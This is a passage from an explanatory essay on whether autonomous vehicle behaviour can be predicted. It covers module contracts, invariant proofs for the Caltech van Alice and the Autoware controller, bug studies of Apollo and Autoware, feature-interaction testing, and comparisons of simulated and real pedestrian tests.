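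| Undecidability and the number of states | Possible for a fixed period, by running the program | No general method, but possible for many particular vehicles | Possible by sampling | Little affected |
| Weak emergence | Needs a full simulation | Possible if an invariant can be found | Needs many simulations | Little affected |

The system's exact path is the hardest thing to predict. How often an outcome occurs is easier to predict, though measuring it takes many runs. If Apollo hit the waiting car in 4 of 20 runs, the best estimate of the collision rate in that scene is 20 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 44 per cent.

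If a property must always hold, designers can often ensure that the system's unpredictable behaviour doesn't violate it. They could program the vehicle at the junction to set off only if it had time to get clear of any car that might have come into view since the last message. Nobody could predict whether it would go or wait when a message arrived at the last moment, but it would be safe either way.

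## Can the behaviour of the whole be proved from its parts?

Engineers can't check every combination of states in a vehicle's dozens of programs, but they can reason about one module at a time and then combine the results. They usually do this with contracts, which state the guarantees each module provides and the assumptions that must hold for it to provide them.

### Two correct modules and a collision

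Suppose a car has a perception module and a braking module. The perception module's contract assumes good visibility and guarantees that the module will report any stationary obstacle within half a second of the obstacle coming within 40 metres.

The braking module's contract assumes that the obstacle is at least 40 metres away when the report arrives, that the car is travelling at no more than 16 metres per second (about 36 miles per hour), and that the brakes can slow it by at least 4 metres per second squared. It guarantees that the car will stop before it reaches the obstacle.

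Each module passes its own tests. The braking module takes 0.3 seconds to react, during which the car travels 4.8 metres. The car then needs another 32 metres to stop, for a total of 36.8 metres, which leaves about 3 metres to spare.

When the modules run together, the car can travel 8 metres before the perception module reports the obstacle. By then the obstacle is only 32 metres away, and the car hits it at about 6 metres per second. Neither module has broken its contract, but the braking module's guarantee depended on a false assumption.

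Graebener, Incer and Murray (2025), in *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three verdicts on a contract. A contract is active if its assumptions and guarantees all hold, fails if its assumptions hold but a guarantee does not, and is idle if an assumption is false. In the example, the perception module's contract is active and the braking module's is idle. A module whose contract is idle is not at fault, whatever it does.

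Engineers can find the mistake before anyone builds the car by working out a contract for the pair. The distance at which the report arrives matters only between the two modules, so they eliminate it. This leaves a condition on the speed *v*:

0.5*v* + 0.3*v* + *v*² / 8 ≤ 40

The two modules together are safe at speeds up to just under 15 metres per second. At 16, they are safe only if the perception module reports obstacles within 0.2 seconds. Lowering the speed or meeting that reporting time would prevent the collision, but working out either limit requires both modules' contracts.

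### From braking to steering

The braking example takes one calculation because the car performs only one manoeuvre. When a vehicle steers, it corrects itself repeatedly, so engineers need an invariant that every correction preserves.

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues illustrate their method with a system that has one continuous variable. The variable could be a vehicle's distance from a kerb, which should stay at 1 metre. Every tenth of a second, the controller checks the distance and makes the vehicle drift towards the kerb or away from it at 1 metre per second. If the vehicle starts between 0.9 and 1.1 metres from the kerb, it stays in that band forever.

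To see why, suppose the vehicle is more than 1 metre from the kerb at a check. The controller steers it back inwards, so it can't leave through the outer edge. If it is 1 metre away or less, it drifts outwards, but only 10 centimetres before the next check, so it gets no further than 1.1 metres. The same reasoning works for the inner edge. When the researchers had a program search for an invariant, it found the wider band from 0.8 to 1.2 metres, which is also correct but less informative.

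They used the same reasoning for Alice, the Caltech van whose steering limit, braking rule and planner had trapped it in an intersection. They modelled the van and its controller as a hybrid system. At each correction, the controller calculates the van's distance from its path, *e*₁, and the angle between the van and the path, *e*₂. It then requests a steering angle of

*φ* = −*k*₁*e*₁ − *k*₂*e*₂

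where *k*₁ and *k*₂ determine how strongly it reacts to each error. As before, the steering can turn by at most *δv* when the van is travelling at speed *v*.

The planner and the brakes are outside this model, which treats their commands as inputs that could arrive at any time. Mitra and colleagues call this an open model and recommend it because it requires designers to write down everything a module's surroundings might do.

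The researchers wanted to prove that the van never strays more than a distance *ε* from its path. But this condition is not an invariant by itself, because a van that is exactly *ε* from the path and pointing away from it will be further away a moment later. They therefore added conditions on the heading and the speed:

|*e*₁| ≤ *ε*

|*k*₁*e*₁ + *k*₂*e*₂| ≤ *Φ*

*Φ* / *δ* ≤ *v* ≤ *v*ₘₐₓ

The second condition keeps the requested steering angle below *Φ*. At the edge of the permitted strip, it rules out any heading that points away from the path. The lower limit on speed ensures that the van can turn its wheels as far as the controller requests.

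Together these conditions form an invariant while the van follows a straight segment of its path. Each correction also brings the van into a smaller set of states, with tighter limits on its deviation and steering angle, until the set stops shrinking. When the van reaches a bend, the angle between van and path suddenly changes. If the segment was long enough for the van to settle, it is still inside the original set after the bend, and the process starts again.

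### What the proof requires of the other modules

The argument works only if the planner, the brakes and the controller meet certain conditions. These conditions are precise enough for engineers to check, unlike the team's original informal assumptions.

| Condition | Module that has to meet it |
|---|---|
| The brakes come on only above a certain speed and go off before the van becomes too slow | Obstacle avoidance |
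| Sharper bends come only after longer straight segments | Path planner |
| A new path starts at the van's position, runs roughly in the direction the van is facing, and arrives when the van is not going too fast | Path planner |
| The time between corrections is short enough for the van's top speed | Path follower |

Suppose *Φ* is 0.2 radians and *δ* is 0.1. The van must then never go slower than 2 metres per second. If the brakes slow it by 4 metres per second squared and the controller acts ten times a second, the controller may respond a tenth of a second late to the end of braking. The brakes must therefore be off by the time the van has slowed to 2.4 metres per second. If they come on at 5 metres per second, they can stay on for at most 0.65 seconds. They can't come on again until the van has sped up, which limits how often it can brake.

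Because the van never stops and never moves at right angles to its path, it always gets closer to the next point on the path, which rules out the stuttering. But this also means the proof doesn't cover a van that brakes to a standstill or sets off from one, and Alice had to do both in the merging test.

The condition on bends is also strict. In the cases that Wongpiromsarn and colleagues plot, even a straight segment of 20 metres allows a turn of at most about 14 degrees, so a planner would have to divide a right-angle turn into at least seven bends. In their example, the controller has to make a correction about every tenth of a second.

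The resulting guarantee is fairly weak. In the plotted example, the limit on the van's deviation starts at about 5 metres and is still more than 3.5 metres, roughly the width of a traffic lane, after 30 corrections. The real van usually stayed much closer to its path, but the proof has to cover the worst case, and some of its steps use generous estimates.

The deviation is also measured from the latest path rather than the lane. If each new path starts at the van's current position, the deviation returns to zero whenever the planner replans, and the van could gradually leave the road without ever being far from its path. Alice did drive off the road during development, when its planner worked this way. The planner must also keep every path far enough from obstacles, and the proof does not cover whether it does.

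The table omits the assumption that the controller reads the van's exact position and heading, because that assumption is part of the model. A van that satisfied every condition in the table could still hit a barrier because of a wrong position estimate, as Alice did in 2005. The proof made the most important hidden assumptions explicit, including the one behind the failure in the intersection, but the proof alone can't show that the list is complete.

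Mitra and colleagues describe checking the invariants as routine once the right assumptions are in place. Guessing a useful invariant is the hard part, because it takes insight into how the system behaves. When they wrote in 2013, fully automatic proofs were becoming feasible for systems with about a dozen continuous variables and linear equations. Alice's equations are not linear, and even the simple model of the van would have been difficult for the automatic tools of the time.

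### The Autoware controller

The proof about Alice concerns a model that the team wrote after the competition. In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) tried to connect a proof to software that people use. Autoware is an open-source driving program that runs on research vehicles and some commercial ones. Its controller receives a planned path as a series of points, each with a target speed, and computes the steering and acceleration needed to follow them.

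Ishii's proof concerns a simpler model, not Autoware's code directly. In the model, which is adapted from earlier work on ground robots, a vehicle drives towards a single point. The model leaves out Autoware's formulas and allows any steering and acceleration that satisfy certain constraints. If it allows at least everything the real system can do, then a proof that the model is safe also covers the real system.

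Ishii used the proof assistant KeYmaera X to prove two properties of the model. First, the vehicle stays within a curved strip leading to its target point, and if it gets close enough to the point, its speed is in the required range. Second, from any such state, as long as the vehicle is moving and the point is ahead, some sequence of commands will bring it to the point at an acceptable speed. The second property doesn't guarantee that Autoware will choose such a sequence.

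The first property applies to Autoware only while Autoware's commands satisfy the model's constraints. Ishii did not prove that they always do, but used a monitoring script to check recordings of simulated drives on a map of Shinjuku, a district of Tokyo. Ishii set 163 driving tasks, ran each in two simulators, and divided the recordings into more than 4,600 short stretches, each ending when the vehicle reached or passed its target point. The table gives the results with a tolerance of 0.2 metres in position and 0.8 metres per second in speed.

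| Share of stretches | Lightweight simulator | AWSIM, with more detailed physics |
|---|---|---|
| Met every constraint and reached the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Met every constraint but missed the target | 0% | 0% |
| Broke a constraint but reached the target | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Broke a constraint and missed the target | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Did not meet the model's starting conditions | 9.4% | 11.2% |

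Encouragingly, Autoware reached its target whenever it stayed within the model, although the proof didn't strictly guarantee this. But 16 per cent of the stretches in one simulator and 23 per cent in the other fell outside the model, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

Ishii concludes from these tests that Autoware follows its path to within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres in position and 0.8 metres per second in speed. At those tolerances, the constraints best matched what the vehicle achieved. With a tolerance of 5 centimetres, the share of stretches that met every constraint and reached the target fell to 64 per cent in the lightweight simulator and 44 per cent in AWSIM.

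The controller probably performed somewhat worse than these figures suggest. Seven tasks in the lightweight simulator and 19 in AWSIM produced no recording because planning or control failed, and Ishii excluded them from the analysis. The cause is unclear, but drives tended to fail on bends with a radius of less than about 5 metres, and Alice also had difficulty with sharp turns.

The study also used no real vehicle and did not try to prove that the car avoids collisions. The monitor ran after each drive, so it could detect that Autoware had departed from the model but could not intervene. Ishii thinks the monitoring would be fast enough to run during a drive, when a monitor could also take over the controls.

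### Tracing a failure through contracts

Contracts can also help engineers explain a failure after it happens. Graebener and colleagues show this with a case loosely based on what happened to Alice. The van approaches an intersection where three cars are already waiting. As it brakes, its laser scanners tilt towards the ground and stop detecting the cars. Once it has stopped, it detects them again but treats them as new arrivals, so it drives into the intersection before its turn. MIT's vehicle Talos once went out of turn for a similar reason.

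The researchers wrote contracts for perception, planning and a tracker that moves the van. The perception contract assumes good visibility and guarantees that the module detects a car exactly where there is one. The planner keeps track of the van's place in the queue, and the tracker moves the van only when it is first.

Their software combines these contracts into one for the whole van and records which of the modules' statements it used to derive each of the van's guarantees. If a log shows that the van broke a guarantee, engineers can use these records to find the statements it was derived from.

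In the example, the researchers had to check only 50 of the modules' 656 statements. They had added 600 of the statements as filler to represent the van's other functions, and only 56 concerned the queue. The method was therefore very good at ignoring irrelevant statements, but it saved little work among the relevant ones.

It identified perception as the faulty module because visibility was good and the module had still missed the cars. That diagnosis depends on how the engineers wrote the contract. If they had added the assumption that the van is level, the perception contract would not have applied, and perception would not have been found at fault. The engineers would have had to ask which module was supposed to keep the van level. Since a van has to brake at intersections, and braking tilts it, the best solution might have been a planner that remembers cars it can't currently see. Graebener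 and colleagues acknowledge that a failed contract can mean either that a module is faulty or that the contract leaves something out.

The method needs complete logs to identify the module reliably. It also can't find a fault that hasn't yet affected the whole van, or two faults that cancel each other out. And if a faulty module makes another module's assumptions false, the method can't determine whether the second module is faulty too.

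Checking each module against its contract would not have identified a faulty module in the collision with the obstacle at 32 metres, because both modules met their contracts. Those contracts do not together guarantee that the car always stops in time at 16 metres per second, so engineers would have had to notice the missing guarantee when they combined the contracts.

### How much of the driving software do proofs cover?

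Most proofs concern a single module. *Safety and progress proofs for a reactive planner and controller* (Karimi, Goyal and Duggirala, 2021) covers two modules together, for a car that races around a walled track without a map. The planner uses laser readings to find the line midway between the visible walls and picks a point on it a fixed distance away. The controller steers towards this point.

The first part of the proof establishes when the visible walls are enough to find the correct line. Let *R* be the range of the laser scanner, *D* its distance from the nearest wall, and *s* the distance from the scanner to the rear axle plus the distance from the axle to the chosen point. On a track of constant width *w*, the conditions come to

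*R* > *w*, *R* > *s* + *w*/2 and *D*² ≥ *s*² − *w*²/4

For a small car with *s* equal to 1.3 metres on a track 2 metres wide, the scanner must have a range of more than 2.3 metres and stay at least 83 centimetres from both walls, so it can be at most 17 centimetres from the middle of the track. If the track is 2.6 metres wide, the scanner no longer has to keep a minimum distance from the walls.

In the second part, the researchers computed all the states the car could reach from a range of starting positions, and the car didn't touch a wall in any of them. After a full lap, the car was back among states they had already covered, so the result applies to every later lap. They did this for five circuits. They also had a small-scale car complete one lap of a cardboard track and one around an office. The proof assumes that the wheels never slip and that there are no other vehicles.

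This result is more ambitious than a proof about a controller alone, because the planner's choices depend on where the controller has taken the car. But it leaves out most of what makes road driving difficult.

Ishii lists several proofs about other parts of the driving software. König and colleagues checked a company's behaviour planner, the program that decides on manoeuvres such as changing lanes. Nenchev and colleagues verified the code of an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car in front. Prebet and colleagues used a proof to build a safeguard for a car steered by a neural network.

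Together, such studies touch on much of the driving software, but engineers can't simply combine the results, because each study concerns a different vehicle and makes its own assumptions. A proof about one company's planner is useful for another company's controller only if the planner's paths satisfy what the controller assumes about them. Alice had difficulty because its planner's paths did not satisfy its controller's assumptions.

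### A proof about a model is not a proof about a machine

The philosopher James Fetzer objected to the idea of proving programs correct in a 1988 article, *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. He argued that a proof can establish facts about a program only as an abstract object. Whether a physical machine behaves as proved also depends on its circuits and surroundings, which people can learn about only from experience.

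The article drew angry replies from computer scientists, but its central point is right, and researchers in the field now make it themselves. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues write in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) that provable guarantees "relate to the model and not the actual system". They think the greatest barrier to certification is ensuring that a formal model agrees with the assumptions engineers made earlier in the design.

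For example, Ishii configured Autoware's controller to limit acceleration and braking to 1 metre per second squared, but the recordings contained values as high as 2.5. It would have been natural to use the configured limit in a proof, which could then have been logically valid but wrong about how the vehicle behaved.

Fetzer's argument is much less damaging if engineers treat a proof as showing only that the vehicle will have a certain property if certain assumptions about it are true. They then have fewer things to test. Nobody can test every drive that Alice might make, but a team can measure how quickly its steering turns at each speed and log how often its brakes come on.

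Ishii's monitoring goes further by measuring how often the software departed from the model. But it did so in a simulator, which is also a model, and a real car on a wet road could behave differently from both models.

### Nobody can fully specify "see the pedestrian"

A proof also needs a precise statement of what a module has to do. This is possible for a controller, which has to keep the vehicle within a certain distance of a path. It is much harder for a perception module that has to detect pedestrians. A pedestrian may be sitting in a wheelchair, carrying a mattress, wearing a costume or standing half hidden behind a van, while a life-size photograph on the side of a bus is not a pedestrian. No one has a definition in terms of camera pixels that covers all these cases, which is the main reason developers train such modules on examples.

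The perception contract for Alice avoids the difficulty by using one variable for whether a car is present and another for whether the van has detected it, and requiring the two to match. This is enough to reason about the planner, but it doesn't help establish whether the perception module satisfies the contract.

Engineers can reduce this problem by specifying something simpler, as Stanley's developers did when they counted any vertical step of more than 15 centimetres as an obstacle. A vehicle that stops for every solid object above a certain size doesn't have to distinguish people from other objects, but it would have to do so to predict which ones might step into the road.

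They can also assume that the car detects pedestrians and prove the rest. For example, they might prove that the car never hits a stationary pedestrian whom the perception module reports at least 40 metres away. Tests would then have to measure how often the module reports such pedestrians by that distance. This result is much weaker than a proof about the whole vehicle, but it identifies exactly what the tests have to establish.

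Even clear requirements can conflict. The 2023 survey by Wongpiromsarn and colleagues gives an example from Singapore's driving handbooks. One advises drivers to leave a 1-metre gap when passing a parked car, and another prohibits crossing a solid double white line. If a car is parked badly in a lane with such a line, and both it and the passing car are 1.8 metres wide, the lane must be at least 4.6 metres wide for the driver to obey both rules. In a narrower lane, the vehicle has to break one rule or wait, and no proof can determine which it should do. But attempting a proof would reveal the conflict before the vehicle met it on the road.

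### Is safety a property of the whole?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety is a property of the whole system and that nobody can judge it by examining a component in isolation. A module that is safe in one vehicle may be dangerous in another. The collision at the start of this section supports her, since the car was unsafe even though both modules were correct. Mitra and colleagues, who favour formal proofs, also conclude from the case of Alice that verifying components separately is not enough.

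Engineers could still derive the safety of the combined perception and braking modules from the individual modules, but only if they compared what one guaranteed with what the other assumed. Leveson's argument is therefore a good reason to reject separate test certificates as proof that the whole system is safe, but it doesn't rule out a proof that includes the connections between modules.

Jennifer Black and Philip Koopman, then at Carnegie Mellon University, took a middle position in *System Safety as an Emergent Property in Composite Systems* (2009). They argued that designers can divide some safety goals completely into goals for the subsystems, but others only in part. When a goal can be divided only in part, the whole system can be unsafe even if every subsystem meets its own goal.

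Dividing a goal can also make a vehicle more cautious than it needs to be. In the obstacle example, the combined contract limits the car to just under 15 metres per second because it has to hold even when the perception module takes the full half second it is allowed to report. If the module usually takes a tenth of a second, the car could usually stop from 16 metres per second with more than a metre to spare.

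Goals that depend partly on other people's vehicles are the hardest to divide among modules. MIT's engineers could have written Talos's assumption that slow objects stay where they are into a contract, but no module in Talos could have made it true. Writing it down would only have warned them that the guarantee would not hold whenever another car moved slowly.

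## Do component tests and simulations foretell behaviour on the road?

A proof about a vehicle rests on assumptions that tests have to establish. Testing usually begins with single modules. Engineers give a module inputs whose correct outputs they know and check whether it produces them, as Stanley's developers did with their first obstacle detector.

Tests of a single module can catch only faults inside that module, and only if they include an input that triggers the fault. If the Roborace engineer's account is right, sending a NaN to the module that received the steering signal would have exposed the problem before the car hit the wall, but someone would have had to think of trying it. Testing each module separately would not have revealed the loop that trapped Alice, because it arose between modules. The value of module tests therefore depends on what share of failures start inside a single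 module.

### Where do developers find the bugs?

*A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) classified 499 bugs that the developers of Apollo and Autoware had fixed by July 2019. It assigned each bug to one part of the software, with 135 in planning, 83 in perception and 57 in localisation. Many of the others never affected a moving car, since 136 bugs concerned configuration and 49 were documentation mistakes. Of the 140 that directly affected driving, 90 were in planning.

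Only five of the 499 bugs came from one module misusing another's interface, and only one of those affected driving. Taken literally, this means that thorough module tests could have caught most of the others.

The newer figures are higher. In *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025) classified 1,331 fixes to the same two programs, made up to November 2023, by type of repair. They found that 6.5 per cent repaired the way modules work together (12.4 per cent in Apollo and 4.6 per cent in Autoware). Another 13.6 per cent corrected how data moved through the software. Some of those faults may also have been between modules, but the category includes data passed between functions inside a single module.

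Both studies probably undercount interactions. The 2025 study included only fixes that changed a single file, but fixing how two modules communicate will often require changes to files in both. Developers can also repair a bug in a different place from where it arises. According to *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), Timperley and colleagues studied 221 bugs in robot software and found that failures often spanned several communicating components even when the repair was in one file. If Caltech's team had fixed Alice's stuttering by changing the planner, a bug database would have recorded one fault in the planning module.

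Developers may also look for a fault in the wrong module at first. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) notes that small failures in early modules show up in later ones, which makes them hard to locate.

In *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched 1,402 closed bugs in ten projects and confirmed that 364 of them, or 26 per cent, were interaction bugs. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is a framework in which separate programs exchange messages. In one example, a program received no data because the name of the channel it listened to was mistyped. In another, a request to cancel a task crashed the control module, and the robot kept moving after it had hit an obstacle.

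That 26 per cent does not apply directly to cars. The projects include software for robot arms and drones but neither Apollo nor Autoware, and the definition covers interactions with hardware and the surroundings as well as those between programs. On the other hand, a keyword search will miss some cases.

Hardware can matter a lot for software that has to work in many cars. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes Tang and colleagues' study of 235 bugs in OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program. About 31 per cent of the bugs concerned its interface with different car models. A developer with only one car could test every module carefully and still miss most of these bugs.

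### Counting failures instead of repairs

Another approach is to make a vehicle fail in simulation and then check which modules were making errors. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did this in *MoDitector* with Pylot, a modular driving program. They ran two existing programs that search for dangerous situations, AVFuzzer and BehAVExplor, for six hours on each of four basic scenarios. They attributed a failure to a module only if it was the only module that made an error during the run.

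AVFuzzer found 51 failures that met this condition and 47 that did not. BehAVExplor found 75 that did and 190 that did not.

| What the researchers counted | Share involving an interaction, or not traceable to one module |
|---|---|
| Bugs in Apollo and Autoware, to 2019 | 1% |
| Repairs to Autoware, to 2023 | 4.6% |
| Repairs to Apollo, to 2023 | 12.4% |
| Bugs in ten ROS projects | 26% |
| Simulated failures of Pylot found by AVFuzzer | 48% |
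| Simulated failures of Pylot found by BehAVExplor | 72% |

The last two rows probably overestimate interaction. The condition is so strict that a failure the planner caused alone isn't counted as the planner's if there was even a harmless prediction error early in the run. Still, all the rows can be roughly right. A vehicle often survives a single error, so most bugs may be in one module while many crashes require errors in several. For predicting behaviour on the road, the crashes matter more than where the bugs are fixed.

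### Functions that work alone and conflict together

Some of the clearest interaction failures occur between driver-assistance functions, modules that each take over one part of the driving. Several of these modules may send commands to the same brakes, and engineers call the result a feature interaction.

*Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) studied a system with four such functions, developed by the company IEE. Cruise control keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. Sign recognition makes the car obey traffic signs. Pedestrian protection brakes for people, and emergency braking brakes for other objects. An integration component decides which command reaches the brakes, throttle and steering when the functions' commands conflict.

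Engineers can easily write a priority rule that seems sensible but goes wrong. Suppose pedestrian protection overrides cruise control, since avoiding a person matters more than keeping pace with traffic. A pedestrian steps out, and the car brakes from 15 metres per second to 5. IEE's pedestrian protection was also designed to accelerate back to the earlier speed once the danger had passed. If the car ahead has meanwhile slowed to 8 metres per second, cruise control's target speed is 8 and pedestrian protection's is 15. Pedestrian protection has priority, so the car accelerates towards the one in front, even though the engineers wrote the rule with braking in mind.

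Engineers could try to find such cases by simulating every combination of conditions. In this study a test had nine inputs, including the speeds of both cars, the pedestrian's position and direction, the position of a traffic sign and the density of fog. Five values for each input would give almost two million combinations, which would take more than seven years to simulate at two minutes each.

The researchers instead used a search program, FITEST. It starts with a varied set of random tests and scores each by how close it came to a failure, for example by the distance between the car and the pedestrian. It then combines and alters the tests that came closest, runs the new ones, and repeats. Tests also score higher if one function overrides another in a way that could break a safety requirement, or if they reach parts of the integration component's program that earlier tests had not.

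A test counted as a feature-interaction failure only if the complete system broke a safety requirement but the function responsible for that requirement did not when run alone in the same situation. IEE had written two versions of the integration component with different priority rules. The researchers ran each search 20 times on each version, for 12 hours each time.

| Aim of the search | Average failures found, version 1 | Average failures found, version 2 |
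|---|---|---|
| Run every branch of the integration component | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Run every branch and break safety requirements | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| The same, and provoke unsafe overriding | 5.9 | 7.2 |

All three searches ran every branch in the integration component, meaning every alternative route at each point where the program makes a choice. Many software teams would regard this as thorough testing, but the first search found less than a tenth of the failures that the third found in version 1. Running a priority rule once shows what it does in only one situation, and these failures depended on the situation.

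The company's engineers had already written rules to resolve the conflicts they knew about. When the researchers showed them four randomly chosen failures, the engineers agreed that each function was sound on its own, said they had not known of the failures, and identified ways to change the rules. This is good evidence that the search found real design faults. But both versions were early models run in a simulator, so the study does not show how many of the faults would have remained by the time the car reached a road.

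Ordinary simulated tests follow one autonomous vehicle through traffic whose movements the tester has fixed. Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, propose using the same kind of search to find simple situations in which several autonomous vehicles affect one another. Skynet and Talos could each have passed any number of tests against scripted cars, because testers would have been unlikely to script a car that reversed, waited and then crept forward as another came alongside.

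### Why a better score need not mean better driving

Developers often judge a perception module by a score, such as the share of camera frames containing a pedestrian in which it detects that pedestrian. The score weights every frame equally, though detection matters much more in some frames than in others.

A detection module that makes fewer errors can be more dangerous on the road if its errors are consecutive. Suppose a camera takes ten frames a second and a pedestrian is in view for 2,000 frames. Module A misses the pedestrian in 20 isolated frames, and module B in 10 consecutive ones. If the planner keeps a pedestrian in its model of the road for 0.3 seconds after the last detection, A's errors make no difference. B's errors remove the pedestrian from that model for 0.7 seconds, during which a car at 10 metres per second travels 7 metres.

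Prediction scores have a similar weakness. A common score is the average distance between the predicted and actual positions of people and cars. Placing a pedestrian 1 metre too close to the pavement counts the same as placing them 1 metre too close to the middle of the road, but only the first error could lead a car to drive through the place where the pedestrian is standing.

Wang and colleagues measured how often a module's errors led to a failure of the whole vehicle in simulation. About 1 per cent of prediction errors above 10 centimetres did, compared with 45 per cent of those above 1 metre. For planning errors, the share rose from 3 per cent above 10 centimetres to 31 per cent above half a metre. For perception errors, it rose from 3 per cent at the lowest threshold to 19 per cent at the highest. Larger errors were more likely to lead to failure, but even at the highest thresholds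 most did not. Removing thousands of small errors could therefore improve a module's average score while leaving the number of crashes almost unchanged.

Developers also test planners on recorded drives. They feed the planner the recorded sensor data and compare the path it chooses with the path the vehicle took. This is inexpensive and uses real data, but the recording continues in the same way whatever the planner decides, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the vehicle followed the planner's path.

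A planner might put the vehicle 2 centimetres too far to the right at each decision. When it is tested on a recording, every decision starts from the recorded vehicle's position, so the error is always 2 centimetres and the planner scores well. If it drives the car itself and makes ten decisions a second, with nothing to correct the drift, the car is 2 metres off its path after ten seconds. Conversely, a planner that passes a parked van on a wider, safer line than the human driver chose can score badly on the recording but drive well.

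Alice's loop could not have appeared in such a test. The planner would have received the positions of a van that had followed its path, so it would never have had to plan for a van that had run wide. To find the loop, the team needed closed-loop testing, in which the software drives the vehicle. Recordings are still useful for checking what a module did with particular inputs, as the exact replays of Apollo's planning showed.

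Closed-loop tests can take place on a road, on a track or in a simulator. Simulation is by far the cheapest, but its results are useful only if the real vehicle behaves like the simulated one.

### A simulated pedestrian and a real car

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) checked whether simulations predict how a real car behaves. They simulated a car meeting a pedestrian, then repeated selected tests on a track with a real car and a dummy.

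The car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, driven on part of a test site in Concord, California. The researchers had built a detailed copy of the track in the simulator from laser scans and photographs. In every test the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed at 1 metre per second, stopped partway, and then walked on. The tests differed in when the pedestrian started (7 to 15 seconds after the car), how far the pedestrian walked before stopping (4 to 7 metres) and how long the stop lasted (1 to 3 seconds).

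The researchers called a run unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre and its side is 0.95 metres from it, so a pedestrian 2.4 metres from the centre is almost touching the car if they are in front of it, but about a metre and a half away if they are beside it. Some runs counted as unsafe were therefore not near-collisions.

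Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2 per cent were unsafe. The researchers chose two of the unsafe tests for the track, along with three that were safe in simulation but close to unsafe ones and two that were safe by a wide margin. They drove 23 runs in all.

| Simulated result | Closest distance in simulation | Track runs | Closest distance on the track | Average on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
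| Unsafe, first test | 2.2 m | 4 | 2.1–6.2 m | 3.6 m | 2 |
| Unsafe, second test | 1.9 m | 4 | 1.6–3.2 m | 2.4 m | 3 |
| Marginally safe, first test | 4.1 m | 2 | 7.2–7.9 m | 7.5 m | 0 |
| Marginally safe, second test | 4.8 m | 5 | 3.4–14.4 m | 8.5 m | 0 |
| Marginally safe, third test | 5.9 m | 3 | 1.9–6.4 m | 4.7 m | 1 |
| Clearly safe, first test | 5.5 m | 3 | 2.8–8.5 m | 6.4 m | 0 |
| Clearly safe, second test | 6.0 m | 2 | 6.4–9.0 m | 7.7 m | 0 |

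The real car was unsafe in 5 of the 8 runs (62.5 per cent) where the simulation had been unsafe, and safe in 14 of the 15 (93.3 per cent) where it had been safe. In one of the unsafe runs, the car hit the dummy.

An unsafe run was thus about nine times as likely in the tests that the simulator had marked as unsafe, so the simulator is a very useful guide to where to look for unsafe behaviour. The exact percentages are much less reliable, because the tests marked as unsafe were run only eight times, and those runs were repeats of just two tests. With eight runs, the true rate of unsafe runs in such tests could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 91 per cent.

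The simulator was also poor at ranking the safe tests. The second marginal test had one of the smaller distances in simulation but the largest average on the track. The third marginal test looked almost as safe as any in simulation but produced a near miss on the track. The simulated distance often differed from the distance in a particular track run by several metres.

Fremont and colleagues replayed the track data to find out why the six unsafe runs happened, and describe their explanations as hypotheses. They attribute the collision to perception, because Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. They attribute the other four to planning, because Apollo kept switching between giving way and going first.

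The first unsafe test produced both the collision and one of the four planning failures, so the same test failed for two different reasons on the same track. A simulation can correctly identify a dangerous situation without reproducing the mechanism that makes it dangerous. A developer who repaired only the fault seen in the simulator might therefore leave the real car almost as dangerous as before.

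### What separates the simulator from the road

Part of the mismatch arose because the track equipment could not start the dummy automatically, so a person triggered it when a countdown ended. To account for this, the researchers measured how the dummy had moved in four of the track runs and re-simulated each of those runs five times with the measured values.

At the worst moment of each drive, the real car and its simulation still differed by 5 to 11, on a scale where 1 means being either 1 metre or 1 second out. Repeated simulations of the same run differed by only 1 to 4. Averaged over the whole drive, the car and simulation differed by about 1, and repeated simulations by less than 0.4. So run-to-run variation in the software explains some of the difference but probably not most of it.

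Extending a guarantee from the simulator to the road requires the worst-case figure. If a real car never strays more than 1 metre from its simulated path, and the simulated car always stays at least 3 metres from pedestrians, then the real car stays at least 2 metres away. If the real car can stray by 5 metres or more, the simulated car would have to keep a distance from pedestrians that few city streets allow. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator was faithful enough to produce similar behaviour but not to support guarantees.

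Several factors may explain the differences between the simulated and real tests. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not model the slight slope correctly. Errors in satellite positioning could make the real car start from a slightly different place. Simulated laser scans contained fewer points than real ones, and simulated images looked different. Apollo also ran on different computers in the car and in the laboratory, which changed its timing.

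The experiment used software from 2019, and some of these causes have since become easier to address. Some newer simulators generate camera images and laser readings with models trained on recorded drives, which can look much more realistic than images built from hand-made shapes. Better images would reduce only one of the differences and would not correct the slope, the timing or the reaction of the brakes. A trained model may also be least reliable in the situations that matter most, such as when a pedestrian is half a metre from the bumper, because recordings contain few of them. Before relying on such a simulator, developers would need to check that the driving software makes the same decisions on generated data as on real data from the same place, because an image that looks real to a person can still change what a perception module detects.

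Results can also differ between simulators. In Ishii's tests, Autoware's planning or control failed in about 4 per cent of the driving tasks in one simulator and 12 per cent in a more detailed one.

### Finding failures is easier than counting them

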